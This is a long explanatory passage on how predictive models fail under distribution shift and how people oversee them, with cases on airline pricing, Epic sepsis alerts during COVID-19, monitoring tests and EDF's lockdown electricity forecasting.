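# Human oversight of AI systems trained on outdated data: cases from COVID-19 and after

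## Why models fail when conditions change, and how people can intervene

A predictive model is a computer program that uses known facts to estimate something unknown, such as whether a customer will buy or a patient will fall ill. Most now use machine learning, in which the program derives its rule from many past cases with known outcomes instead of developers writing the rule by hand. Hospitals, banks and shops use predictive models to raise alarms, set aside money and order stock. When conditions change abruptly, as they did when COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the past cases can stop resembling current ones within days. The people running the model must then decide whether to trust it, correct it or stop it. Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person can review, change or stop its decisions while it is in use.

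### How a model learns from the past

Suppose an airline wants to predict which passengers will buy an add-on, such as a reserved seat. Its developers collect past bookings, each with inputs x (such as how far ahead the customer booked and how many people are traveling) and an outcome y (whether the customer bought the seat). In the simplest version, the program groups bookings with the same x and counts how many in each group led to a seat purchase. If 300 of 1,000 early bookers bought a seat, the program predicts a 30% chance that the next early booker will. Two bookings rarely match on every input, so modern methods replace the groups with a formula that covers all values of x. The developers choose a measure of error, and the program adjusts the formula to make the average error on past bookings as small as possible.

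Going from "30% of early bookers bought" to "this early booker has a 30% chance of buying" requires assuming that next month's customers will resemble last year's. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) treats machine learning as a descendant of the actuarial table and makes this assumption an explicit step in using either. Matissa Hollister, who studies organizational behavior at McGill University, made the same point about the pandemic in March 2020. She wrote in the World Economic Forum's *AI can help with the COVID-19 crisis* that a machine-learning system relies on the implicit assumption that what worked before will still work.

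The usual checks do not test that assumption. In K-fold cross-validation, for instance, developers split the past data into K slices, fit the model on all but one, measure its error on the slice they held back, and repeat until they have held back each slice once. This catches a model that has only memorized its examples. But if all the slices come from the same period, a model can have low error on every slice and still fail the following month.

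### Covariate shift and concept drift

Statisticians describe a population of cases by its joint distribution, P(x, y), the probability of meeting a case with inputs x and outcome y. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, such as the share of customers who book early. A predictive model estimates P(y|x), the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as the share of early bookers who buy a seat.

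Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now requires a different prediction. Some invented figures for the airline illustrate the difference.

| | Customers who book early | Early bookers who buy | Late bookers who buy | All customers who buy |
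|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| After covariate shift | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| After concept drift | 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% |

After the covariate shift, the model's prediction for each kind of customer is still right, although a manager who planned on selling seats to 26% of passengers will sell fewer than expected. After the concept drift, the model still predicts that 30% of early bookers will buy when only 10% do, and it ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Total sales fall to 14% in both cases, so the total alone is not enough to tell which change has happened. The inputs are not enough either, because the mix of customers in the last row has not changed.

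Operators often have little except the inputs to look at, because the true outcome may arrive months after the prediction (label delay) or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that operators therefore track changes in the input data, but that these changes do not show how the model is affected. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) found that even a recent class of models for tabular data can fail without warning when the data shift. The paper's own detector, which works without outcomes, raised false alarms over several harmless shifts.

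Covariate shift can also make a model less accurate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so P(y|x) has not changed, but the program was never trained on that region of x. In the airline's case, suppose the model misjudges 10% of early bookers and 25% of late bookers, because it had fewer late bookers to learn from. Its overall error rate rises from 13% with the old mix to 22% when 80% of customers book late. If customers' habits then change and the two groups' error rates rise to 20% and 40%, the overall rate reaches 36%. Of the 23-point rise, covariate shift accounts for 9 points and concept drift for 14. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a model's loss of performance this way and looks for the subgroups with the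 largest losses.

The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, whereas *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses it only for a change in P(y|x). The narrower sense is more useful to someone choosing a remedy, because the model's rule becomes wrong only when P(y|x) changes.

### An airline's pricing model in 2020

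The airline example has a real counterpart. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that a large international airline used in pricing add-ons. The model estimated the probability that a customer would buy, and was trained on data from March to December 2019. The developers had cross-validated it, but its "area under the curve" (AUC) fell from 75% in training to 50% in testing. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. Random guessing scores 50%, so by this measure the model could no longer tell buyers from non-buyers.

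One input had visibly changed, namely the number of days before departure at which customers made their booking request. During the pandemic people stopped booking far ahead. They also traveled alone more often, on shorter routes and on one-way tickets, which Garg and colleagues read as a sign that essential trips had replaced holidays and business travel. (The length of stay shifted toward zero as well, but the airline recorded zero for every one-way ticket, so this may be largely the same fact counted twice.)

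The researchers used two methods to find out what kind of shift this was. To test for covariate shift, they searched the new bookings for groups whose inputs would have been unusual in the old data. To test for concept drift, they used a causal forest, which compared customers with similar inputs before and after the start of the pandemic and estimated how much their probability of buying had changed. They found both kinds of shift. The causal forest's practical drawback is that it needs purchase data from the new period. The researchers gave it data from March through August 2020 and tested it on September.

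The study does not measure how much of the 25-point fall came from each shift. Covariate shift alone could reduce a model's performance to chance if the remaining customers had become so alike that the inputs no longer separated them. Otherwise, a fall that large suggests that the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed.

### When the decisive factor is missing from the data

Neither definition explains why a relation changes. Often the reason is a factor that the model never received. Let u stand for whether a customer expects the flight to be canceled, and suppose that 30% of early bookers buy a seat if they expect to fly, but only 5% if they fear a cancellation. In 2019 hardly anyone feared one, so the model learned 30%. If 80% of early bookers now fear it, the rate becomes 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, which is the drift in the table above. In general,

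P(y|x) = Σ P(u|x) P(y|x, u), summed over the values of u.

Customers with the same expectations still behave as they did before. Only the mix of expectations has changed, but the airline doesn't record expectations, so the change looks like concept drift in its data.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that distribution shifts usually arise from a change in something unobserved. When the hidden factor influences both inputs and outcomes, P(x) and P(y|x) can change together. Fear of cancellation would plausibly change both, since it makes people book later and spend less on a seat they may never use. Tables of customer or patient records seem especially exposed. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(y|x) are common in such tables because of missing variables, while in image recognition mostly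 the inputs change.

This third kind of failure needs its own name because it has a different remedy. If the airline retrains on fresh bookings with the same columns, the model will learn an average of 10% for early bookers. That average fits neither the customers who expect to fly nor those who don't, and it will be wrong again once the fear fades. A more lasting fix is to add an input that tracks the hidden factor, such as the current cancellation rate. In an experiment by Reddy and colleagues, y rose with x inside every environment, but a regression on x alone learned that y falls as x rises. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden factor improved predictions in new environments.

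However, someone has to know that the factor exists. The main reason to expect that people can improve on a model is that they may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model's inputs do not contain. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) cites emergency room triage and argues that no learning algorithm can make people's expertise unnecessary when they have such information.

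### Meehl's broken leg

A person overrides a model by replacing its output in a particular case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to do this in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the prediction to nearly zero.

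Meehl did not intend the story as a general license to override formulas. One chapter of the same book compares experts with simple formulas across 16 to 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later found a similar pattern in 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were better in 8. In most of the studies, the experts had all of the formula's data and more. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's account of a study in which fourteen counselors forecast the grades of 543 college freshmen. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to be less accurate than the formula,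 though the result was of borderline significance.

Recht shows that much of this follows from how predictions are scored. If people and the formula have the same inputs and are judged on their average success, nobody can do better than following the past rates, as long as those rates persist. Over 100 Fridays, a forecaster who always predicts that Glotz will go will be right 90 times on average. One who predicts "no" on ten of those Fridays, based on hunches that carry no real information, will be right 82 times on average.

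Forecasters sometimes override a formula because they have information it lacks. For yes-or-no predictions, an override is right exactly when the formula is wrong. Suppose an expert overrides the formula in 200 cases out of 1,000. If 120 of the overrides are right, the expert has corrected 120 errors and introduced 80, for a net reduction of 40 errors. If only 80 are right, the expert has added 40 errors. Since experts as a group do not reduce errors this way, Grove and Meehl conclude that most of their supposed "broken legs", the special facts that would justify an override, do not justify one. People miss this because they remember the mistakes they prevented and forget the correct predictions they changed.

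The deduction is slightly too strong, as Grove and Meehl partly concede. It covers every disagreement between expert and formula, including the many in which the expert has no special fact and has only weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. Deliberate overrides might improve predictions even while this inconsistency lowers the experts' overall accuracy. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two effects. If research did show that deliberate overrides help, they wrote, experts should learn to override the formula occasionally, but with a high threshold. The original case meets that threshold because anyone can verify the cast on the leg and everyone agrees that a cast makes a trip to the movies unlikely. Most facts that lead a parole board or an admissions committee to depart from a formula are harder to verify, and people disagree about their effects.

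The formula's advantage depends on stable conditions, which the lockdowns of March 2020 removed. A lockdown order partly passes both of Grove and Meehl's tests. Anyone can verify it, and its effect on the number of flights is close to certain, but its effect on whether the remaining passengers will pay for a seat is guesswork. Unlike Glotz's leg, a lockdown affects every case at once, which suggests correcting the model as a whole before correcting individual predictions.

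People may guess badly too. In her March 2020 article, Hollister acknowledged that they also had no precedents to go by, but she thought they had an advantage over models because they can apply lessons from one setting to another.

### Where people can act

By May 2020 the failures had become news, and Hollister's *Here's how to check in on your AI system* proposed that organizations put two questions to a subject expert, someone who understands the setting, whether or not they know the software. The first is where the training data came from and whether it is still relevant. The second is which factors and causes the designers built in and whether new ones are missing. An expert who answers the first question will find covariate shift and concept drift, while the second is meant to identify missing factors.

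If the answers were worrying, Hollister expected that organizations would need more human oversight in the short term, perhaps with people taking the lead. Her advice was sensible, but she offered no measurements to support it, and the studies that Meehl collected give some reason to fear that more oversight will add errors. Whether oversight helps depends a good deal on where people step in, and they can do so at four points in the process.

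They can change the inputs or the training data: repair a faulty data feed, add a missing factor, give recent cases more weight, or collect new ones. This addresses the cause of the failure, provided the diagnosis is right. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes a test with a model that estimated position and heading relative to a runway from camera images. Its mean squared error rose from 0.17 to 0.885 when the camera had degraded and to 0.771 when the runway was new. Retraining on all the images with equal weight helped somewhat, but replacing the degraded camera helped most in the first case, and favoring recent images helped most in the second. Retraining takes time because a model needs a lot of new data to learn new rules. Hollister added that the effort may be wasted if conditions are about to change again, and she doubted that the shopping habits of spring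 2020 were stable enough to be worth modeling.

People can adjust the model's output. An overlay adjusts the predictions for a whole group of cases. In the invented example, an analyst who sees from the first weeks' sales that early bookers now buy a third as often could divide the predictions for all early bookers by three the same afternoon, without retraining the model. But a wrong guess would affect every case in the group. Garg and colleagues list pricing rules based on domain knowledge among the possible responses to a shift, along with reweighting the data and training separate models, but they tested none of the three.

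People can decide single cases, where they can apply Meehl's override and use facts about one patient or customer. This is slow, and no staff can review every output of a large system, so some systems use deferral, a rule that sends certain cases to a person and leaves the rest to the machine. Work can also pass from people to the machine. In Hollister's example from 2020, fact-checking organizations identified pieces of COVID-19 misinformation for Facebook, and an AI system then flagged the many variations of each. People who review single cases are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should have led them to reject it.

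Finally, they can switch the system off. This removes the model's errors along with any benefits, so the decision depends on what would replace it, and organizations can be slow to decide. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the case of Google's flu model, which predicted outbreaks from search queries. Google researchers had noticed in 2008 that certain searches correlated with flu, and the model was accurate at first. By 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, apparently in part because Google's changes to its own product had altered how people searched. Several attempts to repair the model failed, and Google did not discontinue the project until 2015.

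## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals, spring 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts within four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained that they were getting too many alerts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so pausing the alerts was a serious step. Researchers later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals but did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate.

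### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and converts the total into a risk score. Epic chose the weights using pooled records from three health care organizations, not including Michigan. At Michigan, the software recalculated the score every 20 minutes during a patient's stay.

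The score runs from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that it is the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. A score of 6 or more alerted nurses and other clinicians. The hospital's operations committee chose that threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

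Such a low threshold produces many false alarms by design. If the scores are accurate, a patient who has just reached 6 has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in the next six hours. A hospital may accept this because checking on a patient is quick and missing sepsis can be fatal. But many checks take a lot of time, and clinicians who receive too many alerts may begin to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

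### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured the increase. They collected the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

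| | 3 weeks before first case | 1 week after | 2 weeks after | 3 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 8,593 | 6,861 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 911 | 1,042 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 11% | 15% | 21% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%, but hospitals had also canceled elective surgeries, and the number of patients had fallen by 35%. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the drop to 6,634 patients would still have raised the share to 14%. The increase to 1,363 alerts a day raised it from 14% to 21%. Roughly half of the rise therefore came from fewer patients, and the rest from more alerts.

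This calculation assumes that none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, but some would have, even though elective surgery patients are healthier than most. If they had triggered alerts at the average rate of 9%, their absence would have cut the daily count to about 620 and left the share at 9%. The whole rise would then have come from changes among the patients who remained or arrived. The fall in patient numbers therefore explains at most about half of the increase.

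One week after the first case, the hospitals had slightly fewer alerts than before the pandemic, and the share of patients with alerts had risen only because there were fewer patients. Alerts surged in the third week and reached 1,504 a day by the fifth. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, when its alert rate was climbing. According to Singh, the nurses had described a level of alerts that "felt untenable". Elsewhere, the share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but varied at smaller ones.

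### Whether the model had become less accurate

Two explanations fit these counts. The patients may have been in more danger, in which case the higher scores were correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Or COVID-19 may have caused fevers and other signs that the model had learned to associate with bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift.

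*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, gives the second explanation. It attributes the shutdown to "spurious alerting" and describes a fundamental change in the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. Four months later, Wong and colleagues, including Singh, who had also signed the letter, wrote only that dataset shift (another name for distribution shift) could have caused the increase, and acknowledged that they had not evaluated accuracy.

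The later, more cautious account is better supported. The pause is evidence about workload and how well the alerts fitted the hospital's needs, but it doesn't prove that the model had become inaccurate. Even a correct alert might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections.

The model had already performed poorly at Michigan before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of them with sepsis, and reports an AUC of 0.63, where random guessing scores 0.5. The data run from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported Epic's objection that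 the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false positives. The threshold affects the number of false alerts but not the AUC. Epic's different definition of sepsis is a better explanation for its higher accuracy figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

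Kamran and colleagues found a further weakness in the model when they studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020. When they used every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after clinicians had ordered a blood culture or antibiotics, or shown other signs of a treatment plan, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had begun to act. Pausing the alerts therefore probably deprived Michigan's clinicians of little useful information, although neither study measured how the pause affected patients.

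### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

A hospital can count alerts every day without knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis. It can also check the model's inputs for drift, for example by comparing the share of patients with a fever this week and last year. Both checks are fast, and either could have detected a change in March 2020, but a hospital can't use them to determine whether the alerts are still correct.

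*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at two German hospitals of sepsis models that the researchers had built. They trained the models on older records and tested them on later years. At a community hospital, the share of cases with an alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.963 to 0.956. The rise in alerts had begun before the pandemic, and the researchers thought it probably reflected the growing number of observations in each patient's record. At a specialized heart and diabetes center, the alert rate stayed between 12% and 13%.

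The researchers reported no alert surge during the pandemic at either hospital. This is evidence against the idea that COVID-19 broke sepsis models everywhere, but they published yearly figures, which could hide a surge lasting a few weeks. A stable AUC also does not rule out the problem Michigan's nurses described. If every patient's score doubles, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but many more patients cross the alert threshold. To detect this, a hospital needs to check calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the observed rates of sepsis. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found some shift in the sepsis models' calibration at both hospitals.

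Calibration and AUC both require outcomes, so label delay affects both. The German hospitals took their sepsis labels from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which don't record when the sepsis began. Researchers can estimate the time of onset with the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine signs of organ failure with evidence that clinicians suspected an infection, namely a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics. But a patient who hasn't met the criteria could still do so at any time before discharge. The criteria also depend on what clinicians do, so a pandemic can change the meaning of the labels as well as delay them. If doctors took cultures from COVID-19 patients with failing organs and gave them precautionary antibiotics, those patients could count as septic whether or not they had a bacterial infection.

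Leest and colleagues cite earlier studies of deployed systems in which input drift was only weakly correlated with lost performance. They explain this by noting that the same drift can have different sources. For example, a music streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave might record a sudden drop in listening. Subscribers may be losing interest, in which case more will leave. Or a database fault may have replaced some listening counts with zeros, so that the model receives false inputs although subscribers are as loyal as before.

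The researchers simulated both events and tried to estimate the model's performance without new outcomes. One standard method gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Its estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) was off by 0.01 when listening habits had really changed, but by 0.16 when the database was at fault. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

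One proposed remedy is to reproduce the observed changes in old data with known outcomes. Engineers corrupt the old records in the same way as the new ones, reweight them to match the new population, and measure how the model performs. In a 12-week example where outcomes arrived after 37 days, this helped distinguish faults that seriously affected predictions from those that were merely conspicuous. In week 6, a fault had removed profile data for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have improved the predictions only slightly, and an error in the payment data mattered more.

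However, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but their method can't reproduce a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the recorded data contain no sign of it. A hospital facing a new disease has the same problem, so it still needs outcomes to know whether its model works.

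### A test that ignores harmless shifts

Once outcomes begin to arrive, a hospital has to decide how many errors justify intervening. A few days with many errors may be due to chance, and the patients may change greatly without making the model less accurate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a test that raises an alarm only when a model's error rate has risen by more than an amount chosen in advance. The test is sequential, so users can check the result after every new case.

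In this invented example, a hospital tests a model before using it on patients. The model is wrong in 10% of 1,000 past cases that were not in the training data. The true error rate might be higher, so the hospital calculates an upper bound U of 12.5%. It also chooses a tolerance ε of 5 percentage points, the largest increase it will accept. The alarm line is U + ε = 17.5%.

As outcomes arrive, the hospital calculates the error rate on new cases and a lower bound L on the true rate. It raises an alarm when

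L > U + ε.

Suppose the model is now wrong in 25% of cases. After 200 cases the lower bound might be 16%, so the test continues. After 500 cases, with less uncertainty, the bound might reach 19% and set off the alarm. If the patients have changed a great deal but the error rate is only 12%, the test should not set off the alarm, however long it runs.

The two bounds limit the chance of a false alarm. If the shift is harmless, the true new error rate is at most the old rate plus ε. As long as both bounds are correct, L is no higher than the new rate and U is no lower than the old one, so L can't exceed U + ε. A false alarm can therefore happen only if at least one bound is wrong. If the hospital allows a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

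An ordinary confidence bound would not be enough for L, because it is valid for only one look at the data. Someone who looks every day has many chances to see a misleading result. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this using simulated data whose true average never changed. They set the error rate of an ordinary bound at 10%, but with continuous checking, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded that. Their test uses a wider bound that holds at all times at once, and its false alarm rate stayed within the 10% limit.

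They also applied the test to a program that recognized handwritten digits, using images they had distorted in several ways. Moving the digits within the image arguably looks the least harmful to a person, but it was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 percentage points. People who judge a change in the data by how large it looks may therefore worry about the wrong one.

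The test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so when conditions in a hospital keep changing, months of good results can hide a sudden failure. If a model was wrong in 10% of its first 10,000 cases and in 30% of the next 1,000, the average is still only 11.8%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe fixing this by starting a new test at each point in time and responding to whichever raises an alarm first. This gives a weaker guarantee, about the average time until a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

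More basically, someone has to choose which errors to count and how many to tolerate. For Michigan's nurses, the number of alerts per shift may have been what mattered. A hospital could apply the same kind of bound to the share of patients with an alert, which it can measure without knowing their outcomes. But an alarm would then mean that the alerts were creating too much work, not necessarily that the model had become worse.

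### How clinicians can report a problem

At Michigan, bedside staff raised the warning. Finlayson and colleagues turned this kind of reporting into a checklist that divides the work between frontline clinicians and a governance committee that oversees the hospital's AI systems. Under it, clinicians should watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgment, and ask whether anything in their practice is unusual or has recently changed. The committee should make reporting easy, tell people what happened to the concerns they reported, and monitor the model itself.

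The checklist covers changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behavior. Many are less dramatic than a pandemic. A software update may alter how the record defines a variable, a more sensitive blood test may change the meaning of a positive result, or news of a celebrity's diagnosis may bring in patients with few or no symptoms. For unexpected events such as a new disease, the letter recommends that committees maintain ways for clinicians to report problems. It lists temporarily deactivating the model and retraining it as possible responses, depending on the cause. It also suggests running a model silently when it is introduced in a new setting, so that staff can compare its predictions with outcomes before anyone acts on them.

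This is sensible advice from people with relevant experience, but the letter contains no test of whether hospitals that follow it catch more failures. Reporting is also likely to work better for excessive alerts than for missed cases, because nurses notice frequent interruptions but get no signal when the model fails to flag a septic patient.

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied them to patients from 2017 to 2019. Sepsis prediction deteriorated most, with the AUC falling by as much as 0.09. Among 100 hypothetical patients, 11 of them with sepsis, this meant one additional missed case, which an individual nurse would be unlikely to notice. They also tried several training methods meant to protect models against such shifts in advance, but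 these did no better than ordinary training on the same years.

### The second version

Michigan later resumed its alerts and used the original model until replacing it in late 2024. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and can be adjusted to a hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

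*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was better at every site. Michigan's result was the lowest of the four. One health system needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases and another needed 37, so a threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another.

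The alerts were still a burden at those thresholds. Only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis or later developed it, and clinicians would have had to deal with 21 to 35 individual alerts to find one case of sepsis arising within 12 hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of evaluating such models overstates their accuracy. The study covered 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where the second version ran without alerting staff. The usual method assigns each patient one score: the highest in the hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if it never did. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. But the method relies on knowing when sepsis occurred, which a nurse doesn't know in advance,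 and it discards false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. When the researchers assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

A common remedy for frequent alerts is to mute further ones for eight hours after each alert. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study because it substantially cuts the number of alerts. In the Tufts data, however, muting reduced the AUC to 0.53, close to guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have mattered. This finding comes from one health system and from a version without local adjustment, so other hospitals may see better results. It is still a good reason to test a muting rule on past patients before adopting it.

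### Federal policy on monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, encourages companies to monitor how their AI products perform but has not settled how they should do it. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance that says manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after a product goes on sale. On September 30, 2025, the agency asked the public for practical ways to detect and respond to changes in performance, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Industry groups answered that companies could use existing quality controls, such as complaint-handling procedures, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

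In 2026, Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* listed new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the FDA's priorities, but described them as still to come. The FDA has also been relaxing its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently. A nurse can examine a patient after a sepsis alert, but it is harder to check how a proprietary formula produced the score. The draft guidance also addresses manufacturers, whereas the hospital made the decision to pause the alerts in April 2020.

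## Forecasting electricity demand during the French lockdown

Electricity companies forecast demand a day ahead and can check the forecast against meter readings by the next day. Forecasters therefore face almost none of the label delay that makes a sepsis model hard to judge, and they can correct a model while conditions are still changing. Researchers at the French utility EDF used the lockdown of March 2020 to compare several ways of making such corrections. All of them were mathematical, but some of the most useful also relied on something a person had noticed, such as that weekday demand had begun to look like Saturday demand.

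### How EDF predicts demand

A power grid must always receive as much electricity as its customers use. France can store only a little, and at high cost (*Physics-informed machine learning*, 2025), so power companies schedule their plants from a forecast of demand. Errors in either direction cost money. Tomich (2020) explains in *Power forecasters struggle to find grid’s ‘new normal’* that when a forecast is too high, grid operators have to compensate plants that stood ready but were not needed, and customers ultimately pay. When a forecast is much too low, operators may have to scramble to start more plants and prevent outages.

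EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalized additive model, which estimates a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, built a model of this type from public data, with a separate version for each half hour of the day. Slightly simplified, it is

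demand = a(day) + b(day) × demand yesterday + c × demand a week ago + f(time of year) + g(temperature) + h(long-term trend).

Here "day" is the day of the week, so a and b each have seven values. The functions f, g and h are smooth curves. The researchers estimated these values and curves from data for January 2012 through August 2019.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of a forecast's error as a percentage of true demand. A forecast of 52 gigawatts (GW) when demand is 50 GW has an error of 4%. The model's MAPE was 1.39% between September 2019 and March 15, 2020, and 4.83% between March 16 and April 15. EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts themselves, which amounts to an overlay on the model's output.

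The calendar and the weather were normal for March, but people's activities were not, and the model had no input for how many people were at work. According to the French statistics office, Insee (2020), businesses and public bodies other than the largest industrial users consumed about 27% less electricity than normal between March 23 and April 3, while households consumed about 4% more. The correct forecast for a Tuesday at a given temperature was therefore lower than before, which is an example of concept drift. The model did receive the previous day's demand, which lowered its forecasts somewhat, but it still weighted its inputs as it had in ordinary weeks.

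### Updating the model every day

A week of lockdown gave EDF only seven days of data, too few to train a new model. Obst and colleagues instead started from the old model and adjusted it as each day's demand became known. The table gives the MAPE for their main methods.

| Method | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter without the lockdown date | 3.66% | 1.89% |
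| Kalman filter with the lockdown date | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italy | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Correction from Italy, then fine-tuning on French data | 2.81% | 1.72% |

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time and that can only be measured with noise. The researchers kept the shape of every effect in the model but gave each one an adjustable multiplier. If f(x) is the list of effects for a given day and θ the list of multipliers, then

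demand on day t = θₜ · f(xₜ) + noise,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + a random change.

After each day, the filter compares the forecast with actual demand and moves the multipliers by a fraction of the error:

new θ = old θ + G × (actual demand − forecast), where G = P f(x) / (f(x)ᵀ P f(x) + σ²).

P is the current uncertainty about the multipliers, and σ² is the variance of the noise. When P is small, the filter treats a large error as mostly noise and barely changes the multipliers. When P is large, it attributes most of the error to the multipliers and changes them quickly.

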